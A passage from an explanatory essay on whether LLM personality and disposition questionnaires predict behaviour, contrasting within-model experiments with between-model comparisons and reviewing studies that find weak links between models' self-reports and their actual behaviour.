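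On Liu and colleagues' questionnaire, the unaltered Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B were 15 points apart, while opposing prompts moved versions of the same model more than 80 points apart. Two models are too few to establish the natural spread, but the comparison gives an idea of how far a manipulation can exceed natural differences, and therefore why u may be large.

Models also tend to recommend the same actions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* took one reply from each of ten models from different families to scenarios with two possible courses of action. Even where people split evenly, an average of at least 83% of the models chose the same action. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been about 62%, so the models agreed more than they would have by chance, though they were not unanimous.

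Part of the observed spread may not reflect dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that many apparent differences come from how the tests pose their questions. For example, models may show acquiescence, a known tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 4 points among models, and three-quarters of the variance comes from such habits, the disposition itself has a standard deviation of only 2 points. In the cooperation example, a score that includes these habits would explain 0.06% of the variance in behaviour.

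Some dispositions vary more between models. Cooperation rates ranged widely among Affonso's 25 models, so a game score could distinguish them much more easily, provided the differences don't come mainly from the game's wording. Zhao and colleagues' 80-model study also found stable differences in how agents work. A trait that varies widely but has a small effect could therefore be more useful for predicting differences in cooperation than a trait that has a larger effect but hardly varies between models.

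### What psychologists know about people

Psychologists have studied a similar gap between people and groups. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* credits Peter Molenaar as the first to connect it to *ergodicity*, an idea from physics. In psychology, a process is ergodic if patterns across people match those within each person over time. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives a familiar exception in which faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes.

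Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used repeated measurements to compare correlations between people with correlations within each person. They found that the variance around the average was two to four times as large for individuals as for groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes one of their examples. Fear and avoidance were only ever positively related across people, but some individuals showed no relationship, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

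The parallel isn't exact. People's moods and habits vary naturally over time, whereas researchers deliberately create the differences between variants. An experiment on one model is therefore better evidence of cause than a diary of one person. But it has the same difficulty in predicting differences between individuals. If every model has the same within-model slope β, the slope between models is

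between-model slope = β + Cov(α, D̄) / Var(D̄)

Here D̄ is a model's average disposition score and α is its intercept, which captures everything else about the model that affects the behaviour. The two slopes match only if α is unrelated to D̄. In the earlier example where the slopes had opposite signs, the second term was −2.5. Controlling for capability removes part of this term, but other differences in training can still contribute to it.

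*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* estimated both slopes using data from 11 models. Each model answered questionnaires and did four tasks under 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions. The researchers split every score into the model's average and the deviation from that average, then estimated a slope for each part.

The relationship between two measures can differ greatly within and between models, so knowing one may lead a researcher to badly misjudge the other. In a test of implicit bias, the slope between a model's stated intention to avoid bias and its behaviour was −0.63 within models and −0.03 between them, in standardised units. For neuroticism and caution in a card game, the relationship was close to zero within models but 0.63 between them.

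Neither example is conclusive. The bias questionnaire had versions that described opposite policies, and the researchers reversed the scoring of behaviour to match each version. Since the behaviour hardly changed, the strong negative slope may partly result from this scoring. The neuroticism result was the only significant one of eight between-model relationships for Big Five traits, and the sample was only 11 models.

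Slopes can also differ greatly from one model to another. When the questionnaire about intentions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 in Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the same developer. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

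### Do scores predict differences among real models?

Two studies of 25 models each tested this question directly, and both found that self-reports were poor predictors.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (February 2026) covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. Three people checked that each scenario matched its statement, and ten others chose the better action. The researchers compared self-reports with behaviour only on scenarios where people disagreed, so that a model couldn't follow a clear social norm.

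Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. The self-reports also often failed to rank the models correctly, which they could have done even if every score was too low. Including the scenarios on which people agreed made the relationship between self-reports and recommendations even weaker.

The researchers also checked whether each model gave more supportive advice on the statements it agreed with more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent and sometimes negative. This compares statements within an unaltered model, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the model's disposition. Advice to a user is also only indirect evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

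*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026) compared models' self-reports with people's ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation over five traits was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy human ratings can't easily explain the weak correlation, because the ratings were most reliable for guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, and their correlation with self-reports on that trait was −0.14.

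Verbosity had the strongest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models, and a study with 25 has about an even chance of detecting it. Several of the 25 also came from the same developers and shared parts of their training, so they provide less information than 25 independent models would.

The choice of judge also mattered. Self-reports of responsiveness, a broad trait close to helpfulness, correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. Using only language models as judges would have made the questionnaire look much more valid.

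*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models with lower questionnaire scores for sexism and racism tended to show more of the same bias in other tasks. These negative correlations ranged from weak to strong.

These findings don't rule out a causal effect inside a model. In the cooperation example, the true correlation between models was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 25 models. But the findings do show that a questionnaire that works across variants of one model may not be able to rank existing models. The comparisons also relate scores directly to behaviour, so they don't settle how much a score adds to predictions based on capability.

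### Which kind of evidence should count for more?

Experiments give a reason to expect a relationship to last. A correlation among current models may come only from capability or a shared developer, and it could disappear when companies train the next generation differently. If researchers change the disposition, and the score and the behaviour both change with it under several methods with good controls, the relationship is less likely to be a coincidence of today's models. Experiments also don't depend on how many companies have released a model, since researchers can make as many variants as they can afford.

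The case for testing deployed models is that people have to choose between them. A variant with a large vector added to its activations may be unlike anything a company would release, and a score that tracks this artificial change may miss the differences that ordinary training produces. Researchers need a sample of deployed models to measure how much they differ, how closely their scores follow capability, and how many errors a buyer would make by trusting the scores.

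A measure can track changes in one subject and still be poor at comparing different subjects. Suppose 25 people each own a bathroom scale with a different zero error. Each scale's reading rises by a kilogram when its owner gains a kilogram. But if the zero errors vary more than the owners' weights, the readings are a poor guide to who is heaviest. A model's habit of agreeing with statements could act like a zero error on a questionnaire.

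A correlation can also hold between models but not within one. If models that score higher on neuroticism really are more cautious in the card game, the questionnaire could help someone pick a cautious model, even though changes in a single model's score don't go with changes in its caution. That would be useful while the available models resemble the ones tested, but it would give a developer no reason to think that training a model to score higher on neuroticism would make it more cautious.

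A causal result is therefore more useful for deciding how to change a model, while someone choosing between models learns more from a sample of deployed ones. A company comparing successive versions of its own model is between these two cases. The versions may share much of their training, which makes the slope measured within one model more relevant. But they also differ in capability, so a higher cooperation score in the new version could come from something other than a more cooperative disposition.
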